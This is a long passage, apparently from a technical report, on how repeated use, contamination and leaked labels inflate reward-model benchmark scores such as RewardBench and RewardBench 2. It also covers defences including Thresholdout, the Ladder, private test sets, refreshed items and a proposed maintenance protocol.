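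Feldman and colleagues give the number of possible labels as another explanation. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the answer when there are only two labels, but rules out just one of ImageNet's 1,000. They prove that the number of scores needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of equally plausible labels. This is more protection than the information in each label would suggest, since a choice among 1,000 labels holds only about ten times as much information as a choice between two.

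Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose, starting from a standard model with an accuracy of around 75%. Their best attack considered only the labels that the model ranked as most likely for each image. Narrowing the choice to two labels effectively turned ImageNet into a two-way test. The attack gained only about 3% using 5,000 test scores. They think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident.

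Two-way preference tests lack this protection, and the four-way items in RewardBench 2 have only a little. When random models vote with weights based on their scores, using four responses per item instead of two reduces the gain by only about a quarter, provided there are few models compared with items. If a reward model can rule out two of the four responses, the item becomes a two-way choice for that model.

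Easy items limit the damage, because a good reward model has little to gain on pairs it already gets right. Suppose a model is right on 2,685 of RewardBench's pairs and guesses on the other 300, for a score of about 95%. If its developer submitted 100 versions with different guesses and took the majority vote with reversals, the vote would be right on about 68% of the 300, and the total score would rise to nearly 97%. This gain of almost two points is smaller than the 6 points that 100 versions would gain if every pair were a guess, but it is a large lead among models that already score around 95%.

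### Signs of overfitting in language models

The evidence for language models is less reassuring than for image models. GSM8K is a public set of grade-school mathematics problems, and in 2024 a team from Scale AI wrote a new set of similar problems, called GSM1k. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored little or no lower. Talwar notes that scores on the two sets still correlate, but that the correlation may not be enough to estimate a model's accuracy on new problems.

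GSM1k can't easily separate adaptive overfitting from contamination, since both would make models score lower on its new problems than on GSM8K. Models more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that contamination was at least part of the cause.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high. That is equivalent to winning 51.4% of comparisons with an equally good model instead of 50%.

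Visitors to the Arena type their own prompts, so there is no fixed set of labels to learn. The inflation is another case of the winner's curse, and it grows only slowly with the number of versions. New votes on the published version would gradually remove it. If the versions differed in quality, private testing would also have helped Meta find a better one.

### RewardBench and its successor

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The two scores were less closely correlated among models from outside developers than among models the team had trained itself. The team sees this as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that outside developers may have fitted their models to RewardBench.

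Among the 17 of their own reward models that they used for policy training, scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, partly because the three poor models score badly on everything. With all 17 included, the correlations between RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two halves of PPE range from 0.89 to 0.98. Without the three poor models, the correlation between the two RewardBench versions falls from 0.97 to about 0.90, and the one between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preferences falls from 0.89 to about 0.46.

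Outside developers mostly publish models that work, so their scores probably vary less. The scores of the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 vary about a sixth as much as those of the 17 models. If a group with the full range had a correlation of 0.97, selecting models with such a narrow range would reduce it to roughly 0.56 even without overfitting. The comparison by Malik and colleagues probably also included weaker outside models, so the reduction there should be smaller.

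Their own models also share a training method and use only a few base models and two collections of preference pairs. Outside models include LLM judges and reward models with quite different designs, which are more likely to be good at different things.

The first RewardBench is biased towards models trained on GPT-4's preferences, and the best reward models already score above 95% on it, which leaves little room for improvement. Both problems could also weaken the agreement, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives them as reasons why the benchmark is no longer relevant for the best reward models.

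Comparing similar models is more informative than looking at the overall correlations. The table shows three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from the same Tulu base with the same settings, one they trained from Llama, and Skywork's 2024 model, also built on Llama.

| Base model and training pairs | RewardBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu 8B, Tulu pairs | 78.8 | 60.0 | 18.8 |
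| Tulu 8B, Tulu and Skywork pairs | 85.9 | 68.0 | 17.9 |
| Tulu 8B, Skywork pairs | 87.1 | 65.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu and Skywork pairs | 88.9 | 72.6 | 16.3 |
| Skywork's 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 73.1 | 19.4 |

The two Llama-based models score almost the same on RewardBench 2, but Skywork's is 3.6 points ahead on the original RewardBench. Sampling error would not easily explain that gap, and it is the pattern metric capture would produce. But the Tulu rows show a similar, smaller pattern: the model trained only on Skywork pairs beats the one trained on both collections on RewardBench and loses to it on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues say they tuned their models for downstream performance or trained them for open-ended exploration, so the Skywork pairs themselves seem to suit the first RewardBench.

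A developer who trains on Skywork's pairs can gain an advantage on RewardBench without looking at its scores. This is true whether Skywork consulted those scores when choosing the pairs or the pairs merely resemble the benchmark's. Adaptive overfitting is therefore hard to trace, because another team may have made the choices that caused it.

### What the 20-point drop shows

RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench, with four responses to most prompts and difficult new subsets such as Precise Instruction Following. The 20-point drop in scores between the two therefore doesn't measure how much developers had overfitted the first version.

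Apart from the three poor ones, the models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves scored an average of 19 points lower on RewardBench 2. The six Tulu-based models among them that never trained on Skywork pairs lost nearly 21 points on average. Since these models lost as much as the typical outside model, the new test alone can explain the whole drop. The size of the drop is therefore not evidence of overfitting, though overfitting could still have added a few points to some models' scores, as the Skywork comparison suggests.

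A proper test would repeat the ImageNet experiment with RewardBench. Researchers would make new pairs using RewardBench's original procedure, with two responses per prompt and the same four sections, and score old and new reward models on both sets. If repeated use had inflated the scores, models released after RewardBench should drop more on the new pairs than models released before it. If all the models dropped equally, that would suggest the new pairs are harder.

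### The first RewardBench in 2026

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, describe a late stage in a benchmark's life, when most of the field has moved on and the remaining researchers compete for the last fractions of a percent. Scores on the first RewardBench have reached a similar ceiling, but researchers still use it as a standard comparison. For example, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, test their generative reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench and rank it by the average of the two scores.

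The two benchmarks rank the 17 other models in their comparison very differently. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the highest RewardBench score, 93.8%, but gets only 67.3% on RM-Bench, where seven of the others score 70% or more. JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B has the highest RM-Bench score of the 17, 74.4%, but one of the lower RewardBench scores, 82.2%. Across the 17, the correlation between the two benchmarks is about −0.2. It is about 0.7 among the 14 ordinary models trained by Malik and colleagues, whose RewardBench scores vary only slightly more, so the narrow range of RewardBench scores can't explain the disagreement.

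Overfitting to RewardBench might explain part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. Style might also explain part of it, because RM-Bench controls for style and a reward model can learn to favour polished answers even if its developer never checks a leaderboard. Several of the newer models were also built to reason before judging, which helps most on RM-Bench's mathematics questions. Averaging the two scores hides the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' best model has the highest average, 81.5%, which is less than a point ahead of the Skywork model, but it scores 6.6 points lower than the Skywork model on RewardBench and 8.4 points higher on RM-Bench.

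## Protecting a test set by limiting what it reveals

A benchmark's host can hide the items and their labels, but every score it gives out still reveals a little about them. Two algorithms from 2015, Thresholdout and the Ladder, limit how much is revealed by withholding scores that a developer doesn't need. Their guarantees hold even if a developer uses every result they return to design the next model.

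### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout. When a developer submits a model, the algorithm scores it on an open set of items, which developers can study freely, and on a hidden set. If the two scores are close, the algorithm returns the open score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

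Suppose the threshold is four points and the budget is ten. A reward model scores 82% on the open items and 80% on the hidden ones. The gap is only two points, so the algorithm returns 82%, and the developer learns only that the hidden score is probably within about four points of that. The developer then tunes the model until it scores 90% on the open items, but the hidden score stays at 80%. The gap is now ten points, so the algorithm returns something like 80.6%, and the budget falls to nine.

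The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. Without this noise, a developer could adjust a model until the type of answer changed, and use that to work out the hidden score. Dwork and colleagues set the amount of noise using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an answer can depend on any single record. Changing one hidden label barely changes the probability of any answer, so developers can't fit their models to individual labels.

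The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided that few of them count against the budget. But the constants in the proof are very large. With a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 55 million hidden items to give a host 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within five points of the true accuracy. Even with a budget of one and a useless tolerance of 100 points, it requires nearly 14,000. It therefore provides no guarantee for a benchmark of 1,865 items, the size of RewardBench 2.

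Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used much less noise. The experiment gave an analyst 10,000 hidden examples with random labels and 10,000 random attributes. The analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels best. When the analyst used an ordinary hidden set both to pick the attributes and to test the result, the measured accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout, with a threshold of four points, prevented this overfitting.

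A benchmark of 1,865 items could try the same thing by hiding half of them. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the two halves would differ by more than four points by chance about 3% of the time, which is tolerable. But an answer that may be off by four points can't distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are less than two points apart on RewardBench 2. A developer who trained on the open half would also use up the budget quickly, so the host would need a separate budget for each developer.

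Yes-or-no answers reveal less about the hidden items. SparseValidate, from the same paper, can tell a developer whether the open score is too far from the hidden one, without giving a corrected score. It limits the number of warnings to τ²n/ln m, where n is the number of hidden items, m is the number of questions, and τ is the error allowed in the hidden score. With 1,865 hidden items and 100 questions, the host could give four warnings if the allowed error is ten points, or one if it is five.

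### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) observe in *The Ladder* that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best model so far. Their algorithm reports a submission's score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if the score beats the last reported one by more than that step. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the last reported score. The table shows five submissions from one developer with a step of one point.

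| Submission | Hidden score (%) | Score to beat (%) | Reported score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 78.3 | none | 78 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 79 | 78 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 79 | 80 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 81 | 80 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 81 | 81 |

The developer can't tell whether the second model is slightly better or slightly worse than the first. With that uncertainty, the majority vote described in the last section doesn't work, because it depends on knowing whether each random model scored above or below 50%. A drawback of rounding is that the fourth model got no credit for beating the third by 1.1 points, because the algorithm had rounded the third model's score up to 80.

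The proof works by counting the possible histories of the leaderboard. With a one-point step, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, so a list of when it rose and to what value contains everything the developer has learned from the leaderboard. The error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

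The Ladder needs fewer test items than Thresholdout, but still more than most benchmarks have. With 1,865 items, 100 submissions and the best step size (about nine points), the reported best score is within about 26 points of the true value, with 95% confidence. For 100 models chosen in advance, the corresponding figure is 4.7 points. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the Ladder's error bound only to about 31 points, but reducing it to five points for 100 submissions would take about 280,000 items. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

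Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added noise to both the Ladder's comparison and its reported score. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many items, instead of eight times. The paper also describes an attack that badly biases the original Ladder but has little effect on the noisy version.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a practical version of the Ladder does much better in tests. It sets the step size automatically, requiring a new model to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of 1,865 items, the new one must gain about 0.7 percentage points, or 14 items. When Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random submissions on a test of 4,000 labels, its reported score stayed within the range expected from luck, while an ordinary leaderboard's score became badly inflated.

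They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but not that it helps.

The practical version of the Ladder would work for a benchmark the size of RewardBench 2, as long as its host doesn't claim the formal guarantee. But it would report only each developer's best average. Someone choosing a reward model for factual questions would also want the factuality score, and a separate Ladder for each subset would have far fewer items. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check for clear improvements are already following the Ladder without knowing it, which may be another reason the image benchmarks held up so well.

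### What hosts do in practice

Most hosts use simpler measures, and each of them works against only some of the ways in which a test set can fail.

| Measure | Accidental training on the items | Deliberate training on the items | Overfitting through scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host runs models on private items | Prevents it | Prevents it unless items leak | Doesn't prevent it |
| The host withholds only the labels | Allows training on the text | Developers must label the items themselves | Doesn't prevent it |
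| The host limits submissions | No effect | No effect | Slows it |
| The host encrypts the public files | Mostly prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| The host adds marker strings | Works if trainers filter for them | No effect | No effect |

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a current benchmark with private test items. The benchmark tests language models in 30 languages, partly by asking whether sentences written by professional linguists are grammatical. The team has tested 53 models in 82 configurations and publishes the scores on a leaderboard that it keeps updating. It also publishes some sample items, but none from the live test, so web crawlers cannot collect the test items.

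The grammar labels have only two values, and M-GATE reports each language separately. Both features would help a developer who could test hundreds of versions, so the protection depends partly on how often the host tests models from the same developer. The linguists also selected sentences that were hard for leading models, so closed models probably received some of the items while the team was building the test.

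A host can instead publish the items and keep the labels private. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, has developers upload their predictions to a server that holds the labels. This method would be weak protection for preference pairs, because anyone with a good LLM judge could label most of the published pairs correctly, and a few annotators could label the rest.

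Submission limits are easy to adopt. Suppose a test has 1,865 pairs and someone submits models that guess at random. With one submission a month, a majority vote could raise the score by about 2.5 points after a year, compared with about 16 points for 500 submissions. Rounding scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works when scores are rounded more finely than 1/√n, which is about 2.3 points for 1,865 pairs. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

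If the host also withholds item-level results, a developer can't see which verdicts to change. But researchers need those results to calculate the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores. The host can calculate that margin itself and publish it without the item-level results.

Encryption and marker strings let a host publish test items with less risk that they end up in training data. An encrypted file looks like random characters to a crawler, even if its password is on the same page. A marker string, or canary, is unique text that the host puts in every file so that trainers can find and exclude it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of the files. Talwar notes that Jacovi and colleagues proposed both measures.

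Neither helps once someone has copied a question without its marker into a forum post or another dataset. Markers would probably not have prevented the overlap in the Skywork data either, because Llama generated the matching prompts, so they did not come in a file that could contain a marker.

### Private tests for reward models

Reward models are unusually easy to test in private. Many of the leading ones have open weights, so the host can download a model, disconnect the computer from the internet and score the responses without showing the developer any prompts. Scoring also takes little compute, because RewardBench 2 has about 7,000 responses apart from the Ties subset, and a conventional reward model reads each one only once.

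A closed LLM judge is harder to test because the host has to send the prompts and responses to the company that runs it. The host can withhold the labels, which matters because leaked prompts alone seem to have raised the Skywork scores very little. But the company could store the items and label them later. The host could ask the company to agree not to store them, or use a separate batch for closed judges and treat it as exposed afterwards. To make scores from different batches comparable, the host would need to test some of the same models on each batch.

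Zhilin Wang called for private tests of reward models in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* in July 2025, when all the existing reward-model benchmarks published their data. His example of a private test was the SEAL leaderboard, which Scale AI runs for general language models. It is unclear whether anyone has since built one for reward models. He also suggested training the same policy with each reward model and comparing the results, which would be harder to game but much more expensive.

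A private test would also weaken the incentive Wang describes for keeping training data secret, since no developer could have trained on the test items. Developers could still train on similar items if the host explains how it made the test.

### Whether the secrecy is worth it

Outsiders can't correct labels they can't see. This is a serious problem for a test like the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2, where people only spot-checked the labels. A host can let independent annotators relabel a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If they found six errors in 200 items, the error rate for the whole test would probably be between 1.4% and 6.4%. Readers would then know how far to trust the scores, but the sample would miss most of the wrong labels.

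Readers also have to trust the host not to favour anyone, and benchmark teams often have their own models. Malik and colleagues train reward models, and several of PPE's authors worked on Athene. The host can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file before testing begins, so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody changed the items. The fingerprint can't show that the host's own developers never looked at them. An independent host would be better, but Talwar points out that perhaps only large institutions can keep a test set secure and fresh.

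Private tests also make replication harder, because researchers can't rerun them or study why a model failed. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private testing can limit how often people test, and that its cost can put open-source developers at a disadvantage. The cost objection is weaker for reward models, since scoring 7,000 responses with an eight-billion-parameter model costs little.

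The best way to address the replication problem is to publish half of the items and keep the rest private. Researchers can study failures on the public half, and a much lower score on the private half suggests contamination or overfitting. For a leaderboard that people use to choose a reward model, this seems better than publishing everything, even though each half gives a less precise score than the whole set.

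### Test data that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a different solution: the host publishes each item in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in a cache for each word at each layer. To begin an answer, it needs only this cache and the last word's internal state just before the final layer. Standard training needs the words themselves, because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it. The host would therefore publish the cache, the last word's internal state and the text of the correct answer, but not the text of the question.

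Caches differ between models, so the host would make them with a widely used "anchor" model, and each evaluator would convert them for the model under test. This is a position paper, and it relies on earlier research on connecting parts of different models as evidence that the conversion can work. The paper acknowledges that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from its cache, particularly with an older type of attention, and that outsiders can't read the questions to check them. The caches are also large, at about 50 gigabytes for 100,000 words or parts of words with Llama 2 7B, although compression could reduce that to about 350 megabytes.

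The method assumes that an answer reveals little without its question, which is often untrue of preference pairs. If the host encodes only the prompt, the two responses stay in plain text. If the chosen response says "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the rejected one says "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the pair reveals both the question and the label, and a reward model can be trained on it directly.

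The host could also encode the responses and leave only the label unencoded. But a conventional reward model calculates its score from the final state of the response's last word, without generating any text, and the published files would already contain that word's state just before the final layer. The model under test would contribute only its last layer and its scoring layer, so the result would depend mostly on the anchor model.

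A developer could also still train the scoring layer on the published states, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs only two scores and a label, not the words of the prompt. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each state has 4,096 numbers, and the scoring layer has one weight for each. With more than twice as many weights as there are pairs in a 1,865-pair test, the layer could almost certainly learn to order every pair correctly without learning anything about quality.

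The proposal suits LLM judges better than conventional reward models. The host could encode the prompt and both responses together, and the judge would write its verdict as ordinary text. The method would exclude closed judges unless their providers accepted caches as well as text. For conventional reward models, the method could keep the text away from web crawlers, but an encrypted file does that more simply and lets the reward model read the whole response.

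## Replacing test items over time

Hiding a test set slows the damage from reuse but doesn't stop it, so a host can also replace the items. Replacing items also helps reward-model benchmarks because their responses go out of date. Some pairs in the original RewardBench only test whether a reward model rejects an answer from Alpaca 7B, an early chat model. A reward model that passes this test may still misjudge the subtler mistakes of a 2026 policy.

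### Where new items come from

The best-known approach is to write questions from recent material. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a test for general language models that uses sources such as new mathematics competitions, news articles and scientific abstracts. Programs check every answer, so a new batch needs no judges. The team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to wait a month before publishing each new batch. The second update replaced 132 of 1,000 questions, a little below that rate. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, still describes the same schedule.

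LiveCodeBench adds new programming problems over time from contest sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder. Each problem has a date, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training cutoff. White and colleagues cite earlier findings that accuracy on problems from the contest site Codeforces fell sharply after the cutoff. Among problems from before the cutoff, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, which makes it less likely that accuracy fell simply because the later problems were harder.

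A host can keep a private test set and refresh it in cycles instead of relying on a month's delay. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) describes a plan to do this for a test of programming in obscure languages such as Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra share the private problems only with evaluators who agree not to pass them on, and never publish which ones a model solved. The leaderboard keeps old results, with dates, beside the new ones. Sharma and Chopra argue that overall scores reveal too little for anyone to train towards particular problems. That is plausible for programs, where a failed attempt reveals little about the right answer, but not for preference pairs, where a majority vote can recover many of the labels from overall scores alone.

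Another option is to rewrite items or generate new ones. LiveBench rewords competition problems and reorders their answer options. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one language model writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks and another checks them. Experts who solved a random tenth of the questions found wrong answers in 3% of the machine-learning sample and none in the two finance samples. The pipeline can produce a new test whenever the old one leaks. However, the team plans to publish the pipeline, and a developer could then use it to make training questions of the same kind.

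The best protection against leaked labels is to have models predict outcomes that aren't known yet. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models evidence up to a cutoff date and has them predict later outcomes, such as which of four papers will receive the most citations. The protection ends when the outcomes become public, since newer models can train on them. Most of the qualities people want a reward model to judge, such as tact or clarity, can't be tested this way because they don't have a later outcome to check against.

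### Recent items that a model may already have seen

A newly published text may have appeared elsewhere earlier. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, test how well language models predict newly published text, using a July 2026 collection of 7,000 samples. They say they can't guarantee that the text was absent from training. Publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, and a model may have been trained on another copy. For example, a news site may reprint an agency report from the week before, and a new code file may contain a function that programmers have copied for years. The risk also grows as the collection ages, because later models can train on it.

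Some reward-model developers now choose benchmarks by comparing their release dates with the base model's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, started from DeepSeek models released in January 2025. They left out six older benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, and used seven released between December 2024 and October 2025. Their rule allows benchmarks up to a month older than the base model, on the reasonable assumption that the model's developer has usually finished collecting training data by then.

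This makes leaks through the base model unlikely, but the reward model was also trained on the team's preference data. Those data include 36,255 pairs from HelpSteer3 and 12,000 from the training part of LitBench, and the paper also uses test sets from both collections. Testing on a separate part of the same collection is legitimate, but the result shows how the reward model does on the kinds of items it was trained on. The relevant date is that of the newest data used at any stage of training, including the preference pairs.

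The rule also doesn't account for repeated use, since a developer can tune a reward model on any benchmark that is public during development. And it soon leaves no eligible benchmarks. None of the 13 that Wang and colleagues list would qualify for a base model released in 2026.

### Choosing items on which reward models disagree

Labelling new items is expensive, so a host may want to label only the ones that best separate the reward models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They collected prompts from six public benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rewrote them to be more varied and complex. They then sampled 1,000 prompts, drew five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models, and scored all 5,000 responses with every reward model.

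Because reward models use different scales, the method first rescales each one's scores to run from 0 to 1:

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores that the reward model gave to any response. For reward models A and B and two responses to the same prompt, the discrepancy is:

D = |[s′_A(response 1) − s′_A(response 2)] − [s′_B(response 1) − s′_B(response 2)]|

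D is the difference between the preferences of two reward models, A and B. If A prefers response 1 by 0.4, D is 0.7 when B prefers response 2 by 0.3, and 0.1 when B prefers response 1 by 0.3. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, the method selects the ten response pairs with the largest D. Claude Sonnet 4 then picks the better response in each pair, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the reward models' wins and losses into a ranking. This takes 450 judgements, whereas labelling every pair of responses would have taken 10,000.

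| Reward model | Agreement with the judge (%) |
|---|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8 |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6 |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0 |
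| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9 |

The last model in this table has the highest average in the RewardBench 2 table, 84.1%. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate the model's robustness, and that their method is less sensitive to overfitting.

The ranking hardly changed across five runs with different prompts and language models, but it is unclear exactly how many cases the table is based on. With ten cases per pairing, each reward model would appear in 90 cases, and no whole number out of 90 gives 24.9%. The figures may come from a larger set of 4,500 cases, which the team also used to train a reward model. The paper reports that this training raised the overall RewardBench 2 score by 3.1 points, but the gains on the six subsets average only 1.2 points.

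### Whether last place shows overfitting

The 24.9% agreement was measured on selected cases, so it does not show that the reward model would do worse than guessing on ordinary pairs. When two reward models choose opposite responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge. The ten figures in the table average 49.9%, as they would if nearly all the selected cases were such disagreements, and ten excellent reward models would also average about 50%. Suppose two reward models agree on 95% of ordinary pairs, and one of them matches the judge on three quarters of the rest. That model is then only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the other.

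The rescaling also affects which disputes the method selects, because one extreme score can shrink all of a reward model's other differences. Suppose B's scores run from −10 to 10, and A and B disagree on two cases:

| Case | A's rescaled margin | B's margin before rescaling | D | D if B's lowest score is −50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 point | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.30 |

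The method would normally select case 2, where B is more confident. If B gives a single garbled response a score of −50, the range of its scores triples and the method selects case 1, where A is more confident. If reward models tend to be right when they are confident, B will lose more often, although its verdicts have not changed. Luo and colleagues don't report whether this happened to the Skywork models. Repeating the selection with ranks instead of rescaled scores would show how much such outliers affect the selection.

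The test also applies a different standard from RewardBench 2, where most rejected responses contain an error or break a rule. In this test, the responses come from strong language models, and the judge weighs accuracy together with clarity, conciseness, depth and other qualities. In one published case, both responses correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, and the judge picks the more comprehensive one while a Skywork model picks the shorter. A reward model that is good at finding errors could still often disagree with the judge on such pairs. The prompts also aren't entirely new, since rewriting a public question may leave its content recognisable.

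Relying on one language model for the labels is a smaller problem. On 200 of the selected cases, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, and with two other LLM judges at least as often. Labelling errors at that rate couldn't bring a good result down to 24.9%. The agreement is also much higher than people usually reach on preference pairs, which suggests many of the selected cases have a clear winner. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B therefore seems to make some bad mistakes that other reward models avoid, though the experiment can't show how common they are.

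Overfitting to RewardBench 2 is only one possible cause. That benchmark came out about a month before the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, so the developers had little time to tune repeatedly on its scores. They could, however, have selected training data to suit earlier benchmarks. All three V2 models ranked in the bottom four, so something in their shared training is probably part of the cause. The winner is also not clearly the better choice for training, because in the PPE experiment the policy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored slightly below the untrained Llama model.

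Selecting test cases on which reward models disagree is an efficient way to find a reward model's worst mistakes. It is less suitable for a permanent leaderboard, because the cases depend on which models are compared, and each added model requires new cases comparing it with every other model.

### Comparing scores across versions

When a host replaces test items, scores can change even if the models stay the same. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions a live benchmark keeps, 70% of those it removes and 40% of those it adds. Replacing a sixth of the test then lowers the model's score from 61.7% to 56.7%. A benchmark that removes its easiest tasks first will regularly cause drops like this, so a score from March can't be compared with one from September.

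The remedy is to run the same models on the old and new items. LiveBench limits its leaderboard to 40 to 50 models partly so that the team can afford to do this each month. To separate added difficulty from lost overfitting, some of the models must be ones that nobody could have fitted to the old items, such as models released before those items. In this invented example, the reference model is of that kind:

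| Reward model | Old items (%) | New items (%) | Expected on new items (%) | Unexplained drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| X | 85 | 78 | 78.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 85 | 73 | 78.5 | 5.5 |

The reference model's odds of a correct answer fall from 2.33 to 1.5, a ratio of 0.64. If the new items reduce every model's odds by the same proportion, the odds for a model with 85% accuracy on the old items fall from 5.67 to 3.64, which corresponds to 78.5% accuracy. On that assumption, the added difficulty accounts for almost all of X's drop but only about half of Y's.

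The unexplained 5.5 points could come from overfitting to the old items, contamination, or a change in subject matter that disadvantages Y. They could also be partly due to chance, since the 95% margin of error is just over five points with 1,000 items in each version and independent errors. The margin would be smaller if the models tend to fail on the same items.

The assumption of proportional difficulty is safest when the reference models are about as good as the models under test, but older models are often weaker. A host can avoid this problem by training a few strong reward models itself without looking at their benchmark scores. Most conventional reward models also have open weights, so the host can rerun them years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed judge at any time.

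### When to retire a test

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, is an example of a popular test that stayed in use too long. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that at least 59.4% of those tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

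The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that models often failed. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If the tests for these problems rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 problems could score no more than about 84%, unless it had learned what the faulty tests expect. Xu and colleagues put the top score at 79.2%, so faulty tests accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

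Faulty labels matter most near the top of a leaderboard because good models get most of the sound items right. Auditing the best models' errors is therefore an efficient way to find faulty labels, and Islam and colleagues also had experts check questions that their strongest models missed. A benchmark should no longer be used to rank the top models if most of their remaining errors turn out to be mistakes in the benchmark, if their scores are too close to separate, or if their scores drop on new items by more than the added difficulty explains.

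A retired test can still serve as a quick check for broken reward models. Treating small score differences on it as progress is a mistake, though some papers still do this with the original RewardBench.

### A maintenance protocol for a reward-model benchmark

The protocol below combines methods from several benchmarks with the statistics of test-set reuse. It is not an established standard, and its sizes and thresholds are judgement calls.

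| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Development set | An existing public benchmark, such as RewardBench 2, plus all expired private items. Developers may tune on it, and its scores don't count towards the ranking. |
| Private set | 1,800 items in three batches of 600. Every six months the host adds a new batch and publishes the oldest. |
| Scores | Each developer gets one scored submission per six-month batch cycle. The host publishes rounded scores and margins of error, without item-level results. |
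| Release dates | The host dates every batch. Developers state the date of the newest data in the base model, the preference pairs and any written guidance for a judge. |
| Overlap reports | Developers report eight-word matches with the development set, and any item templates they trained on. The host searches public preference collections for the private prompts. |
| Reruns | The host runs 20 open reward models on each incoming and outgoing batch, including five it trained without consulting the benchmark. |
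| Retirement | Every six months, annotators recheck 100 items that the best models miss. The host retires a subset if over half of those labels are wrong or disputable, or if its top five models are statistically tied for two cycles in a row. |

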